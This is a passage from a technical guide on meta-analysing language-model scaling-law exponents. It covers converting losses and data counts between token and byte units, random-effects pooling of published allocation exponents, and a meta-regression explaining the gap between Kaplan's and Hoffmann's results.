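The team trained 988 models with an architecture called the Byte Latent Transformer, which reads bytes and groups them into segments inside the network. A new segment starts where the next byte is hard to predict, and adjusting the threshold for difficulty changes the average segment length without changing the number of parameters. These models covered six average lengths from 1 to 12 bytes. The team also trained 320 models with conventional tokenizers, ranging from one that uses single characters to SuperBPE, whose tokens can span several words and average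 6.16 bytes. The models had 50 million to about 7 billion parameters and used 5 × 10^18 to 2 × 10^21 operations of training compute.

For each budget and token length, the team found the best amount of data from an IsoFLOP curve. It then fitted

best training bytes ∝ C^p·T^q,

where T is the number of bytes per token. If q were 1, the best number of tokens per parameter would be the same for every tokenizer. If q were 0.5, the best number of bytes per parameter would be the same.

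| | Latent models | Conventional tokenizers |
|---|---|---|
| p (95% interval) | 0.475 (0.467 to 0.483) | 0.501 (0.471 to 0.532) |
| q (95% interval) | 0.479 (0.458 to 0.500) | 0.446 (0.387 to 0.506) |
| Range of bytes per token | 1 to 12 | 1.01 to 6.16 |
| Implied fall in best bytes per parameter over that range | 10% | 18% |
| Implied fall in best tokens per parameter over that range | 13-fold | 7-fold |

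Both estimates of q are close to 0.5 and far from 1, so bytes are the better unit. At 10^20 operations, the optimum was about 60 bytes per parameter for both kinds of model. If 20 tokens per parameter is optimal for a tokenizer with 4.57 bytes per token, then by the same byte count the optimum for SuperBPE would be about 15 tokens per parameter.

The ratio of 60 bytes per parameter transfers less well to other studies because it counts only parameters outside the embeddings (and, in the latent models, outside the layers that read and write bytes). A conventional model near the optimum at 10^20 operations has about 970 million such parameters and 280 million in its embeddings, so 60 bytes per counted parameter is 47 bytes, or about 10 tokens, per total parameter. That is half of Hoffmann's 20. The ratio therefore generalizes the form of the Chinchilla rule, a constant ratio of data to parameters,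 better than its value, although Limisiewicz and colleagues present it as a generalization of the rule. They used the same learning rate for every model, which may have shifted the value, and their training text was also different.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, fitted a version of the Chinchilla form with data measured in bytes. They found that models reading single bytes did best with about 3.2 times as many bytes per parameter as models with a conventional tokenizer, whereas a constant ratio in bytes would make the two equal. But the byte models were also trained differently, reading four bytes at a time for the first 30 percent of training, which let them cover 1.9 times as much text in the same number of training steps. Wang and colleagues also included the output layer in their parameter counts, and that layer makes up about a fifth of a 16-layer conventional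 model and almost none of a byte model. The 3.2-fold gap therefore can't be attributed to the tokenizer alone, but it is still a reason to keep a wide margin around any ratio carried over to byte models.

Bytes aren't comparable across languages either. Russian and Hindi need two or more bytes for most letters, and the best ratio at 10^20 operations was about 96 bytes per parameter for both, compared with 62 for English and 58 for French. Limisiewicz and colleagues tested the effect of encoding by inserting a meaningless byte between the real bytes of English text. This doubled the bytes without changing the content, and the best ratio rose from 62 to 91. If the amount of content alone set the optimum, the ratio would have doubled. When one model learned all six languages, their best ratios nearly converged, at 69 to 78.

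### Earlier work on vocabulary size

Tao and colleagues asked how large a vocabulary should be for a given budget. They trained models with 33 million to 1.13 billion parameters outside the vocabulary and varied the vocabulary from 4,000 to 96,000 tokens. They wrote the compute as

C ≈ 6·(N + V·d)·H·f(V),

where N excludes the vocabulary, H is the training text in characters and f(V) is the number of tokens per character. A larger V makes the model more expensive per token but reduces the number of tokens. They found that the best N grows as C^0.50 and the best number of vocabulary parameters as C^0.42, and predicted that Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 32,000, should have had at least 216,000 tokens. Their loss formula gives the vocabulary its own penalty, with an exponent of 0.671, compared with 0.447 for the other parameters and for data.

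In their fits, letting the vocabulary grow barely changes the allocation exponent. Vocabulary parameters make up about 6 percent of the total at 10^20 operations, so the total parameter count grows with compute C as roughly C^0.495.

Their estimate of f(V) is useful to reviewers when a paper gives its vocabulary size but not its bytes per token:

f(V) = 0.0064·(ln V)² − 0.1581·ln V + 1.2047.

The curve gives about 3.0 characters per token for a vocabulary of 4,096, 4.0 for 32,768 and 4.3 for 131,072. Above about 230,000, it wrongly predicts that larger vocabularies produce more tokens, so it shouldn't be used there. It describes only one kind of tokenizer on one mix of mostly English text.

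Limisiewicz and colleagues reached the opposite practical conclusion, that the best token length falls slightly as compute grows. In their latent models it fell from 3.7 bytes at 10^20 operations to 3.3 at 2 × 10^21. They point to three differences in method. Tao's larger vocabularies came with larger embedding tables, which burden small models more than large ones. Tao's tokenizers also covered only a narrow range of token lengths, and his team fixed the context length in tokens when testing, which favours long tokens.

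The measure of loss also affects which vocabulary size looks best. Tao's team subtracted the loss of a model that predicts tokens only from their overall frequency, and justified this unigram-normalized loss by its correlation of 0.989 with bits per character. Schaeffer and Koyejo read the 56 points off Tao's plot and found that the correlation came almost entirely from differences between model sizes, and was only 0.057 within sizes. At every model size, bits per character was lowest with the largest vocabulary tested, 96,256, while the normalized loss was lowest with vocabularies between 10,240 and 48,128. Schaeffer and Koyejo also traced the predicted optimal vocabulary to a units error in the released fitting code. The account of the trade-off between vocabulary and compute in Tao's paper still holds, but its vocabulary recommendations shouldn't be included in a pooled estimate.

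### Conversion table

The table lists the conversions a reviewer is most likely to need.

| Reported quantity | Common unit | Conversion | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters without embeddings | Total parameters | Add V·d, plus any learned position table | α and a, mostly in small models |
| 6ND without embeddings | 6ND with all parameters | Multiply by total N / reported N | a and the compute–loss exponent |
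| Nats per token | Bits per byte | Divide by 0.693 × bytes per token of the test text | E, A and B |
| Training tokens | Training bytes | Multiply by bytes per token of the training text | B |
| Tokens per parameter | Bytes per parameter | Multiply by bytes per token of the training text | Nothing, if the parameter counts match |
| Perplexity per word | Bits per byte | Take log₂, then divide by bytes per word | E, A and B |
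| Bits per character | Bits per byte | Divide by bytes per character | E, A and B |
| Unigram-normalized loss | Nats per token | Add the loss of the unigram model, if reported | The formula, if the vocabulary varies |
| Operations per token | Operations per byte | Divide by bytes per token | Nothing |

The last row is useful for comparing how much compute models need to run. *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (2024) makes this comparison for models tested on text that another program has already compressed.

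Conversion factors have errors too. If a paper doesn't report bytes per token and the plausible range is 4.2 to 4.6, the loss in bits per byte is uncertain by about 5 percent in either direction. This is large compared with the differences between well-trained models, so the reviewer should add it to the study's standard error when pooling losses.

### What no formula converts

A loss in bits per byte still depends on the test text. Legal documents are more predictable than chat logs, so a conversion factor derived from a tokenizer can't turn the loss on one into the loss on the other. Losses in different languages can be roughly corrected for the number of bytes each language needs to express the same content. At 10^20 operations, Limisiewicz's models scored 0.96 bits per byte on English and 0.46 on Russian. Russian needs about twice as many bytes for the same sentences, so its corrected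 loss is about 0.92 bits per byte of equivalent English text. The same correction puts all six languages between 0.84 and 0.96, but the remaining spread is larger than the gain from doubling the compute. When the models are public, the reviewer can avoid the problem by running them all on the same text.

Differences in training text are harder to deal with because they can change the exponents themselves. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) derives the exponent for data, β, from two properties of a text: how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer, and how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance. The predictions agreed well with training runs of two kinds of transformer on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. If the theory holds more widely, two studies that use different training text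 can have different true values of β, and converting units will not remove that difference.

Data quality has a similar effect. Marathe, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Token Ceiling*, cite earlier experiments in which noise in the data changed the exponents, and Pearce and Song cite work by DeepSeek in which cleaner text favoured spending more of the compute on model size. A reviewer can't convert data quality to a common unit, but can add filtering to the coding sheet and use the recorded details of the data as moderators if enough studies share each value.

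## Pooling estimates with a random-effects model

Once the estimates are sound and in common units, the reviewer can average them using one of two models. The models differ in whether they assume that all the studies share one true value.

### Two models and their weights

The common-effect model, which the Cochrane Handbook calls fixed-effect, assumes that they do:

y_i = θ + e_i.

Here y_i is the estimate from study i, θ is the shared true value, and e_i is sampling error with standard error s_i. The best weights are the inverse variances, 1/s_i².

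The random-effects model gives each study its own true value:

y_i = μ + u_i + e_i.

The true values average μ and vary around it with variance τ². (This τ has nothing to do with the threshold τ for screening designs.) An estimate now differs from μ for two reasons, so its variance is s_i² + τ² and its weight is

w_i = 1/(s_i² + τ²).

In both models, the pooled estimate is Σw_i·y_i/Σw_i, and its standard error is 1/√Σw_i. Adding τ² makes the weights more equal, as in the earlier example with Hoffmann's faulty fit.

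Ganong, Garg and Kasy (2026) build on the same model in *Literature Review and Evidence Aggregation*, a guide for economists. They use the distribution of true values mainly to predict the effect in a new setting. Forecasters of AI progress similarly want to predict the exponent for the next set of training runs, and care about the average of past papers only insofar as it helps them do so.

The usual measure of disagreement is Q, the sum of squared differences from the common-effect mean, each divided by its sampling variance:

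Q = Σ(y_i − θ̂)²/s_i².

If k studies differ only by chance, Q averages k − 1. The share of the variation that exceeds what chance would produce is I² = (Q − (k − 1))/Q, or zero if that is negative.

I² is easy to misread when standard errors are tiny, as they often are in scaling research. Suppose two studies report exponents of 0.50 and 0.51, each with a standard error of 0.0025. Q is 8 and I² is 88 percent, in the highest band of Cochrane's rough guide for medical trials. Yet over a 1,000-fold rise in compute, the two exponents give optimal model sizes that differ by only 7 percent. τ, the square root of the heterogeneity, is more useful because it has the same units as the exponent.

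Deeks and colleagues advise against using a test of Q to choose between the models, because the test often misses real differences when there are few studies. Choosing the simpler model by default is also risky. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* examined 31 Cochrane reviews that had not used a random-effects model and found potentially moderate or large heterogeneity in 26.

### Estimating τ² and the intervals

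The reviewer has to estimate τ² from the spread of the results. The older DerSimonian–Laird method finds the value that would make Q equal to its expected size:

τ² = [Q − (k − 1)] / [Σv_i − Σv_i²/Σv_i], where v_i = 1/s_i².

Cochrane now recommends restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which picks the τ² that maximizes

−½·Σ ln(s_i² + τ²) − ½·Σ (y_i − μ̂)²/(s_i² + τ²) − ½·ln Σ 1/(s_i² + τ²).

The logarithms in the first sum penalize a τ² that is too large, and the squared differences penalize one that is too small to account for the spread. Ordinary maximum likelihood uses only these terms and underestimates τ², because μ̂ is computed from the same data and so is closer to the estimates than μ is. The last term corrects for this, much as dividing by k − 1 instead of k does for a sample variance. If all the studies have the same standard error s, REML gives the sample variance of the estimates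 minus s², or zero if the result is negative.

The usual 95 percent confidence interval for the mean, called the Wald-type interval, is μ̂ ± 1.96 standard errors. It treats τ² as known, so it is too narrow when there are few studies. The Hartung–Knapp correction multiplies the squared standard error by

Σw_i·(y_i − μ̂)²/(k − 1)

and replaces 1.96 with a value from the t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. That value is 2.26 for ten studies, 2.78 for five, 4.30 for three and 12.71 for two.

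Neither interval describes how much the true values vary. For that the reviewer needs the prediction interval, the range in which the true value of a new, comparable study should fall:

μ̂ ± t·√(τ² + SE²),

where SE is the standard error of the mean and t again has k − 1 degrees of freedom. With 100 precise studies and a τ of 0.03, the confidence interval extends only 0.006 either side of the mean, but the prediction interval extends 0.06. More studies would keep shrinking the first and barely change the second.

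None of these methods works well with only two or three studies. Deeks and colleagues encourage prediction intervals only when there are a reasonable number of studies, for example five or more. For two or three, they suggest comparing the Wald-type interval, which is probably too narrow, with the Hartung–Knapp interval, which may be far too wide. The Hartung–Knapp interval can also be too narrow if the estimate of τ² is zero.

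### A mean that no study supports

Three published allocation exponents serve as an example. Besiroglu and colleagues got 0.513 from the recovered Chinchilla runs, with a standard error of 0.018. Porian and colleagues got 0.497 with well-tuned training (95 percent interval 0.49 to 0.50) and 0.835 when they imitated Kaplan's setup (0.82 to 0.85). A 95 percent interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard errors for Porian's two estimates are about 0.0026 and 0.0077.

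| Estimate | Standard error | Common-effect weight | Random-effects weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.513 | 0.018 | 2% | 33% |
| 0.497 | 0.0026 | 88% | 33% |
| 0.835 | 0.0077 | 10% | 33% |

The common-effect mean is 0.530, with an interval of 0.526 to 0.535 that contains none of the estimates. Q is about 1,756, compared with the 2 expected from chance alone, and I² is above 99.8 percent.

The common-effect mean is sensitive to rounding, because Porian's team rounded its interval limits to two decimals. An interval printed as 0.49 to 0.50 could run from 0.485 to 0.505, which would double the standard error and change the mean from 0.53 to 0.60.

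The REML estimate of τ² is 0.036, so τ is 0.19. That is far larger than any of the standard errors, so the three estimates get almost equal weight. The random-effects mean is 0.615, which implies that the optimal model size grows 70-fold when compute grows 1,000-fold. None of the three estimates implies growth close to 70-fold. The two lower exponents imply 31- and 35-fold growth, and the higher one implies 320-fold growth.

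The method of estimating τ² hardly affects this mean, but τ² itself is 0.024 with ordinary maximum likelihood and 0.048 with DerSimonian–Laird.

The Wald-type interval for the mean is 0.40 to 0.83, and the Hartung–Knapp interval is 0.14 to 1.09. The prediction interval is −0.33 to 1.56. An exponent above 1 would mean that developers with more compute should train on fewer tokens, and a negative exponent would mean that they should build smaller models. The calculation gives such values because it estimates a normal distribution from only three points, which don't look like draws from one.

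The model also treats the three true values as independent draws, although the estimates 0.497 and 0.835 come from one team, which used the same web text and range of model sizes for both. The team got 0.497 by changing how it counted compute and how it trained the models, so the gap of 0.338 is the measured effect of those changes. A random-effects model treats this gap as unexplained variation, and the reviewer loses the most informative comparison in the data.

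### Three independent compute-optimal estimates

A fairer test of the method would use estimates from independent teams that all aimed for compute-optimal training. DeepSeek's scaling study and Meta's Llama 3 report are obvious candidates, but neither exponent has a published interval that a reviewer could turn into a weight. DeepSeek's exponent, which Ferbach and colleagues quote as 0.524, also describes operations per token instead of parameters.

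*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 0.53, again without an interval. This is easy to mistake for the model-size exponent because the paper writes the formula as N*(C), but N* is the number of training tokens, so the exponent for model size is about 0.47. The printed constants are also rounded, and with them the formula gives 10.5 trillion tokens at the largest model's budget, well below the paper's own extrapolation of 16.55 trillion. Czech and colleagues recovered an exponent of 0.537 from Meta's plot, which gives 15.8 trillion, so 0.463 is a better value for a.

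Other candidates are unsuitable for different reasons. *Neural Scaling Universality* reports an estimate of 0.52 from 323 data points but gives no interval. *Using Transformers to Generate 3-Manifold Triangulations* (2026) provides intervals, but its models generate descriptions of three-dimensional shapes, not text. Its IsoFLOP exponent is 0.49, with an interval of 0.48 to 0.50 under one kind of bootstrap and 0.47 to 0.51 under another, so the choice of bootstrap would change the study's common-effect weight by a factor of four.

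A usable third estimate comes from the models with conventional tokenizers that Limisiewicz and colleagues trained. Their exponent for data was 0.501, which makes the exponent for model size 0.499, with a standard error of about 0.016. Pooling it with Besiroglu's refit and Porian's tuned result gives a very different picture. (The three parameter counts still differ slightly in what they include.)

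| | With the Kaplan-style estimate | Compute-optimal estimates only |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 0.513, 0.497, 0.835 | 0.513, 0.497, 0.499 |
| Common-effect mean | 0.530 | 0.497 |
| Q, expected value 2 | 1,756 | 0.8 |
| τ | 0.19 | 0 |
| Random-effects mean | 0.615 | 0.497 |
| Wald-type interval | 0.40 to 0.83 | 0.492 to 0.502 |
| Hartung–Knapp interval | 0.14 to 1.09 | 0.491 to 0.504 |
| Prediction interval | −0.33 to 1.56 | 0.487 to 0.508 |

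The pooled exponent of 0.497 is credible, but the intervals around it are too narrow. Porian's estimate has 96 percent of the weight, so the pooled result is close to that single estimate. The same team tuned its models on one collection of web text and repeated the experiment on another, where the exponent was 0.518 (0.49 to 0.54). Using that estimate instead raises the pooled exponent to 0.511 and more than triples its standard error.

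An estimated τ of zero is also weak evidence that the true exponents are equal. The Q-profile method, which keeps every value of τ² for which the observed Q would not be unusual, gives a 95 percent interval for τ from 0 to about 0.05. If τ were 0.05, most true exponents would lie between 0.40 and 0.60, and the optimal model would grow 16- to 63-fold with 1,000 times the compute.

The standard errors also don't cover choices made in the analysis. Ferbach and colleagues point to the Gemstones study by McLeish and colleagues, where the allocation exponent ranged from 0.46 to 0.80 depending on how the team fitted it. A reviewer could allow for this by adding a variance for analytic choices to every study. An extra standard deviation of 0.03 would be defensible, since reasonable refits of the Chinchilla runs range from about 0.50 to 0.57.

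DeepSeek's estimate of 0.524 and Llama 3's 0.463 have no intervals, so including them requires assuming a standard error. With 0.02 for each, the REML estimate of τ is still zero and the pooled exponent is still 0.497. This is reassuring about the mean, but the result is stable mostly because Porian's estimate has so much weight. For Llama 3, refitting the recovered runs with a bootstrap would be better than assuming a standard error.

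### When to refuse a single average

Cochrane requires reviewers to pool results only if the studies are similar enough for the average to be meaningful. The average of the pool that includes the Kaplan-style estimate is not useful to a forecaster who knows how future models will be trained. The relevant exponent is near 0.5 if developers tune their models well, and near 0.84 if for some reason they copy Kaplan's settings. The mean of 0.615 would suit only someone who did not know which case applied and thought the higher exponent had a one-in-three chance.

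That one-in-three chance depends on which papers the reviewer selected, so it can change without any new evidence about language models. Porian and colleagues tabulate 11 exponents of their own, with an unweighted average of 0.65. Most come from intermediate steps between Kaplan's set-up and the tuned one, so testing more of these steps would change the average even if the underlying facts stayed the same.

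Averaging can still make sense when Q is large. If ten well-run studies differed by a few hundredths for reasons nobody could identify, a random-effects mean with its prediction interval would be a sensible summary. The case against an average is strong when a known characteristic splits the estimates into separate groups, especially if the mean falls in the gap between them. Even without a known cause, such a gap conflicts with the normal distribution that the standard model assumes. Ganong and colleagues found that a more flexible distribution fitted significantly better than the normal one in three of their four larger collections of economic studies, but three estimates are too few to run that test.

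Any decision to exclude the Kaplan-style estimate of 0.835 has to follow from a rule that would apply whatever the result, such as admitting only studies that tuned the learning rate and batch size to each model size. That rule would exclude the estimate even if it were 0.50. Deeks and colleagues warn that reviewers can almost always find some feature that makes an outlying study different, so the estimate should not be dropped just because it is far from the others.

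### Several estimates from the same runs

Most meta-analysis formulas assume that sampling errors are independent, and scaling papers break this assumption all the time. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods on overlapping sets of runs. If m estimates each have standard error s and their errors have correlation ρ, their average has a standard error of

s·√[(1 + (m − 1)·ρ)/m].

If three methods each give an estimate with a standard error of 0.02, their average has a standard error of 0.012 when the estimates are independent and 0.019 when their pairwise correlation is 0.8. In the correlated case, the extra methods add almost no precision. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) applies two estimators to one set of runs and describes their agreement as a sensitivity check "rather than independent validation".

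Hoffmann's intervals are also easy to misread, because they run from the 10th to the 90th percentile and so cover 80 percent. The IsoFLOP interval of 0.462 to 0.534 corresponds to a standard error of 0.028. A reviewer who took it for a 95 percent interval would get 0.018 and give the estimate 2.3 times too much weight. The team computed the percentiles from 100 samples, each containing 80 percent of the data. If it drew these samples without replacement, the true standard errors would be about double those the intervals imply, because estimates from samples that share most of their runs vary too little.

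Repeated refits of the same data cause the most extreme double counting. Besiroglu's team, Czech's team, Sun and Xiao, Schaeffer and colleagues, and Li and colleagues have all fitted laws to recovered Chinchilla points. Pooling five refits as if they were independent, each with a standard error of 0.018, would give a combined standard error of 0.008, even though no one trained any more models. Because the errors are almost perfectly correlated, the correct figure is still close to 0.018. A reviewer can report the spread among the refits as a measure of the effect of analytic choices.

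Some refits contain no information about the allocation exponent. Li and colleagues tested one that sets α equal to β, a simplification Muennighoff and colleagues had used earlier. This fixes the exponent at exactly 0.5 whatever the data are, so a reviewer who pooled it would be counting an assumption as a result.

The inclusion rule of one estimate per set of runs prevents double counting, but a team with several separate sets can still contribute several related estimates. A three-level model allows for that:

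y_ij = μ + u_j + v_ij + e_ij.

Here u_j is the amount by which team j's true values differ from the overall mean, with variance τ_b², and v_ij is the further difference of its i-th true value, with variance τ_w². The sampling error is e_ij. If a team contributes m estimates with equal, independent sampling errors, their average has a variance of

τ_b² + (τ_w² + s²)/m.

A team can't reduce the first term by publishing more estimates. If τ_b is 0.03 and both τ_w and s are 0.02, a team with ten estimates gets 1.7 times the weight of a team with one. A two-level model that treated every estimate as a separate study would give the team with ten estimates ten times the weight.

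When the estimates come from the same runs, their sampling errors are correlated too, and the three-level model needs those correlations as an input. Papers rarely report them. A reviewer with the raw runs can estimate them by applying every method to the same bootstrap samples. Otherwise the reviewer has to assume a value, such as 0.8, and repeat the analysis with others.

Robust variance estimation avoids the need to know the correlations. It takes the residuals r_ij = y_ij − μ̂, adds them up within each team with their weights, and only then squares them:

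Var(μ̂) = Σ_j (Σ_i w_ij·r_ij)² / (Σ w_ij)².

If a team's estimates all err in the same direction, their residuals add up and the variance correctly increases. The method accounts for correlation using the differences between teams, so it needs many teams. Corrections exist for small numbers of teams, but they are not enough when there are only a handful.

The robust standard error can fail badly, as the pool with the Kaplan-style estimate shows. Besiroglu's residual is −0.102, and Porian's two residuals, −0.118 and +0.220, add up to +0.102. Because Porian's high and low estimates partly cancel, the robust standard error is 0.048, less than half the ordinary 0.110. With two teams, the teams' weighted sums of residuals are always equal in size and opposite in sign, so they give almost no information about the uncertainty.

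### Pooling α and β together

A reviewer who wants both exponents of the Chinchilla form should pool them as a pair, since one fit produces both and their errors are linked. Write study i's estimates as a vector y_i = (α_i, β_i). The multivariate random-effects model is

y_i ~ N(μ, S_i + T),

where S_i is a 2 × 2 matrix with the sampling variances of α_i and β_i on the diagonal and their covariance off it. T has the same layout for the variation in true values across studies. The weights become matrices, W_i = (S_i + T)⁻¹, and the pooled pair is

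μ̂ = (ΣW_i)⁻¹·ΣW_i·y_i.

A study that reports only one of the exponents can still contribute, because the covariance carries some of its information over to the other.

The covariance also determines how precisely the pair fixes the allocation exponent. To a good approximation,

Var(a) = [β²·Var(α) + α²·Var(β) − 2αβ·Cov(α, β)] / (α + β)⁴.

With Besiroglu's estimates of α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, each with a standard error of 0.02, the standard error of a is 0.009 if the correlation between the errors is 0.8 and 0.027 if it is −0.8. For the compute–loss exponent γ, the standard error is larger at the positive correlation, at 0.010 compared with 0.003. When α and β err in the same direction, their ratio hardly changes, so a hardly changes either, but γ rises or falls with them.

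The printed table is too heavily rounded for a reader to recover the correlation between the estimates of α and β. The standard error of 0.018 for a suggests a correlation of about 0.2 if the standard errors of α and β are exactly 0.02, but before rounding they could be anything from 0.015 to 0.025, which allows correlations from roughly −0.5 to 0.5. Besiroglu's team estimated the full covariance matrix from its bootstrap fits, and anyone can obtain it by rerunning the team's public code, which few other scaling papers make possible.

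T has three unknowns, so three or four studies are too few to estimate it usefully. If only the allocation exponent a matters, it is better to compute a and its standard error within each study and use the single-quantity model.

### Published syntheses of scaling exponents

No formal meta-analysis of language-model scaling exponents seems to have been published by December 2026, although one could be easy to miss. The closest thing is a table in Ferbach and colleagues' paper that lists the compute–loss exponents of ten earlier papers, along with their compute formulas and datasets. The team read five sets of exponents off figures. The table has no standard errors, and the team did not pool the values or estimate τ².

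Sartor and Thompson (2024) describe their robotics study, *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, as a meta-analysis. They screened 327 papers for experiments that varied data, model size or compute and that reported how often robots succeeded at their tasks. They fitted a separate power law to each experiment with at least three data points.

| Varied quantity | Papers with usable experiments | Power laws |
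|---|---|---|
| Data | 20 | 147 |
| Model size | 11 | 43 |
| Compute | 1 | 24 |

The power laws provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests, because many come from the same paper. The 147 data exponents come from papers that reported over seven each, on average. If exponents from the same paper had a correlation of 0.5, the 147 would carry about as much information as 35 independent ones. All 24 compute exponents come from a single paper, so an interval based on their spread can't reflect differences between research teams.

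Three data points are also too few to weight a study by its precision. A power law with a constant has three coefficients, so it can usually fit three points exactly, leaving nothing to estimate the error from. The paper's background table also swaps Kaplan's exponents for data and model size, listing 0.076 for data and 0.095 for model size. Medical reviewers guard against such mistakes by having two people extract every number separately.

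## Training regime as a source of disagreement

The gap between the exponents 0.835 and 0.497, which the random-effects model left unexplained, has known causes. Porian and colleagues started from a replication of Kaplan's setup and corrected it one step at a time until it reproduced Hoffmann's result. Meta-regression accounts for these causes by including each correction as a moderator.

### Long runs and short budgets

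Kaplan's team designed its training schedule for convergence, with 250,000 steps covering 131 billion tokens. The learning rate rose over the first 3,000 steps, a warmup that keeps early training stable, and then fell slowly along a cosine curve. Such a schedule makes sense if the final loss is what matters.

Kaplan's team estimated the compute-optimal model size, the one with the lowest loss at each level of compute, from losses partway through long runs. These losses are a poor substitute for those from runs planned to be short. Kaplan's warmup lasted 1.57 billion tokens, by which point a model with 79 million parameters has reached the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Half of the 16 models in Porian and colleagues' experiment are smaller than that, so under Kaplan's schedule they pass the ratio while the learning rate is still rising.

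When every model uses the same long warmup, small models have to train for longer than they should to get past it. At a fixed budget, training on more tokens leaves room for fewer parameters, so the apparent optimum at small budgets is a model that is too small. At large budgets the warmup is a minor part of the run, and the apparent optimum is about right. A line fitted to all the budgets is therefore too steep, so the estimated exponent relating optimal model size to compute is too high. Leaving the last layer out of the counts and using the same large batch for every model also raise the exponent, because they too distort the results for small models most.

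### Correcting Kaplan's setup step by step

Porian and colleagues analysed over 900 training runs of 16 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They used two text collections: RefinedWeb, about 600 billion tokens from a general web crawl, and OpenWebText2, about 30 billion tokens that resemble Kaplan's training text. At each of 12 compute budgets, from 1.25 × 10^16 to 2.6 × 10^19 operations, they interpolated between model sizes to find the best size. They then fitted a power law to the 12 optima.

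| Setup | RefinedWeb exponent (95% interval) | OpenWebText2 exponent (95% interval) | Optimal tokens per parameter on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan | 0.835 (0.82 to 0.85) | 0.864 (0.82 to 0.90) | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer counted | 0.706 (0.69 to 0.72) | 0.699 (0.66 to 0.72) | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.602 (0.59 to 0.62) | 0.603 (0.57 to 0.63) | 7 to 50 |
| Cosine decay matched to each run | 0.571 (0.56 to 0.59) | 0.574 (0.54 to 0.61) | 10 to 39 |
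| Tuned optimizer, no decay | 0.497 (0.49 to 0.50) | 0.518 (0.49 to 0.54) | 14 to 16 |

The top row corresponds to Kaplan's exponent of 0.88 before the batch-size adjustment that gave 0.73.

Kaplan's counts left out the last layer of a language model, which turns the model's internal values into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This layer makes up 8 percent of Porian's largest model and 94 percent of the smallest.

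The team set the warmup length in tokens equal to the model's parameter count. It tested this rule on a 108-million-parameter model trained on 2.1 billion tokens. Warmups between a quarter and eight times the recommended length gave losses within 0.02 nats of each other. At 16 times, which for this model is close to Kaplan's 1.57 billion tokens, the loss was about 0.05 nats higher than under the rule.

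The last correction concerns the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters during training. With Kaplan's batch of half a million tokens, the smallest model reaches 20 tokens per parameter after only about 200 steps. The team ran 642 small experiments to find good learning rates and batch sizes, and fitted power laws to predict both from model size. The smallest model then trained for about 2,500 steps with batches of about 41,000 tokens. Because small batches make gradients noisier, the team also raised β₂, an optimizer setting, to average gradient information over more steps.

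All the tuning experiments stopped at 20 tokens per parameter, which could have favoured Hoffmann's answer. The team estimated that ideal tuning at every ratio would change the exponent by less than 0.032. That limit is small compared with the total gap of 0.338, but it is as large as the whole effect of adding decay.

Reviewers with access to raw runs can check whether a study's loss curve extrapolates to larger runs. If it doesn't, the study may have tuned its small models badly. In this experiment, with tuned settings, a power law with an irreducible loss predicted the loss of a larger run, at 8 × 10^19 operations. The same formula extrapolated poorly for the other setups.

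### Hoffmann's explanation

Hoffmann's team attributed the disagreement to Kaplan's fixed learning-rate schedule. Most readers took this to mean the decay, since the supporting experiment varied only the decay. Porian and colleagues found that matching the decay to each run lowered the exponent by only about 0.03 on either dataset, and they obtained an exponent of 0.497 with no decay, so decay was neither sufficient nor necessary to produce Hoffmann's exponent. Kaplan's schedule also had hardly any decay in the relevant range, because the optimal runs never used more than 10 billion tokens, and by then a cosine schedule set for 131 billion tokens has lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5 percent.

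But a schedule also includes warmup, and warmup and decay together account for 0.135 of the 0.338 gap on RefinedWeb. If Hoffmann's explanation is read as covering both, it accounts for about 40 percent of the gap.

Decay still lowers the loss, and Porian and colleagues found that the benefit grew with compute. But decay changes the allocation exponent only if it helps some splits of a compute budget more than others. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters and measured the loss before and after decay. Decay lowered the loss more for larger models and for longer training. At a fixed budget, a larger model gets fewer tokens, so these two trends work against each other. This may be why decay hardly changes the exponent, though neither team tested this directly.

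Ajroldi and colleagues also found that the best learning rate was up to four times higher with decay than without. Porian's settings for a constant learning rate might therefore not suit runs with decay, and the table has no row that combines a tuned optimizer with matched decay. This gap matters to forecasters because developers usually use both.

### Writing the meta-regression

A meta-regression adds moderators to the random-effects model. Nakagawa, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Location-scale Meta-analysis and Meta-regression as a Tool to Capture Large-scale Changes*, set out the standard form for ecologists. For this experiment it becomes

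y_i = b₀ + b₁·layer_i + b₂·warmup_i + b₃·decay_i + b₄·tuned_i + b₅·text_i + u_i + e_i.

Each of the first four moderators is 1 if the setup includes that correction and 0 if it doesn't. The variable text_i is 1 for OpenWebText2 and 0 for RefinedWeb. As before, u_i is the remaining variation in true values and e_i is sampling error. The imitation of Kaplan has the code 0, 0, 0, 0, and the final setup has 1, 1, 0, 1. The third value is 0 in the final setup because the team dropped the decay when it tuned the optimizer.

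With equal weights, each fitted coefficient for a correction is the average of its effects on the two texts.

| Moderator | Effect on RefinedWeb | Effect on OpenWebText2 | Fitted coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer counted | −0.129 | −0.165 | −0.147 |
| Shorter warmup | −0.104 | −0.096 | −0.100 |
| Matched decay | −0.031 | −0.029 | −0.030 |
| Tuned optimizer | −0.105 | −0.085 | −0.095 |

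The coefficient for text is only 0.009. The standard deviation of the ten exponents is 0.126, and the moderators reduce the unexplained part to about 0.011. Most of this reduction follows from the coding. An intercept and four coefficients fit five setups perfectly on either text alone, so only differences between the texts can remain. The small residual is good evidence that the effects carry over from one text to the other, but it can't show whether the list of causes is complete.

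The ten rows aren't independent either. The first two setups use the same training runs but count the parameters differently. Most of their noise cancels when we compare them, so the estimate of the last layer's effect is more precise than the two separate intervals suggest.

### Why the order of corrections matters

On RefinedWeb, tuning contributed a drop of 0.105, measured from the shorter-warmup row. That row is the proper baseline because the tuning step, which ended at 0.497, also removed the decay. Measuring from the row with decay, at 0.571, gives a drop of 0.074.

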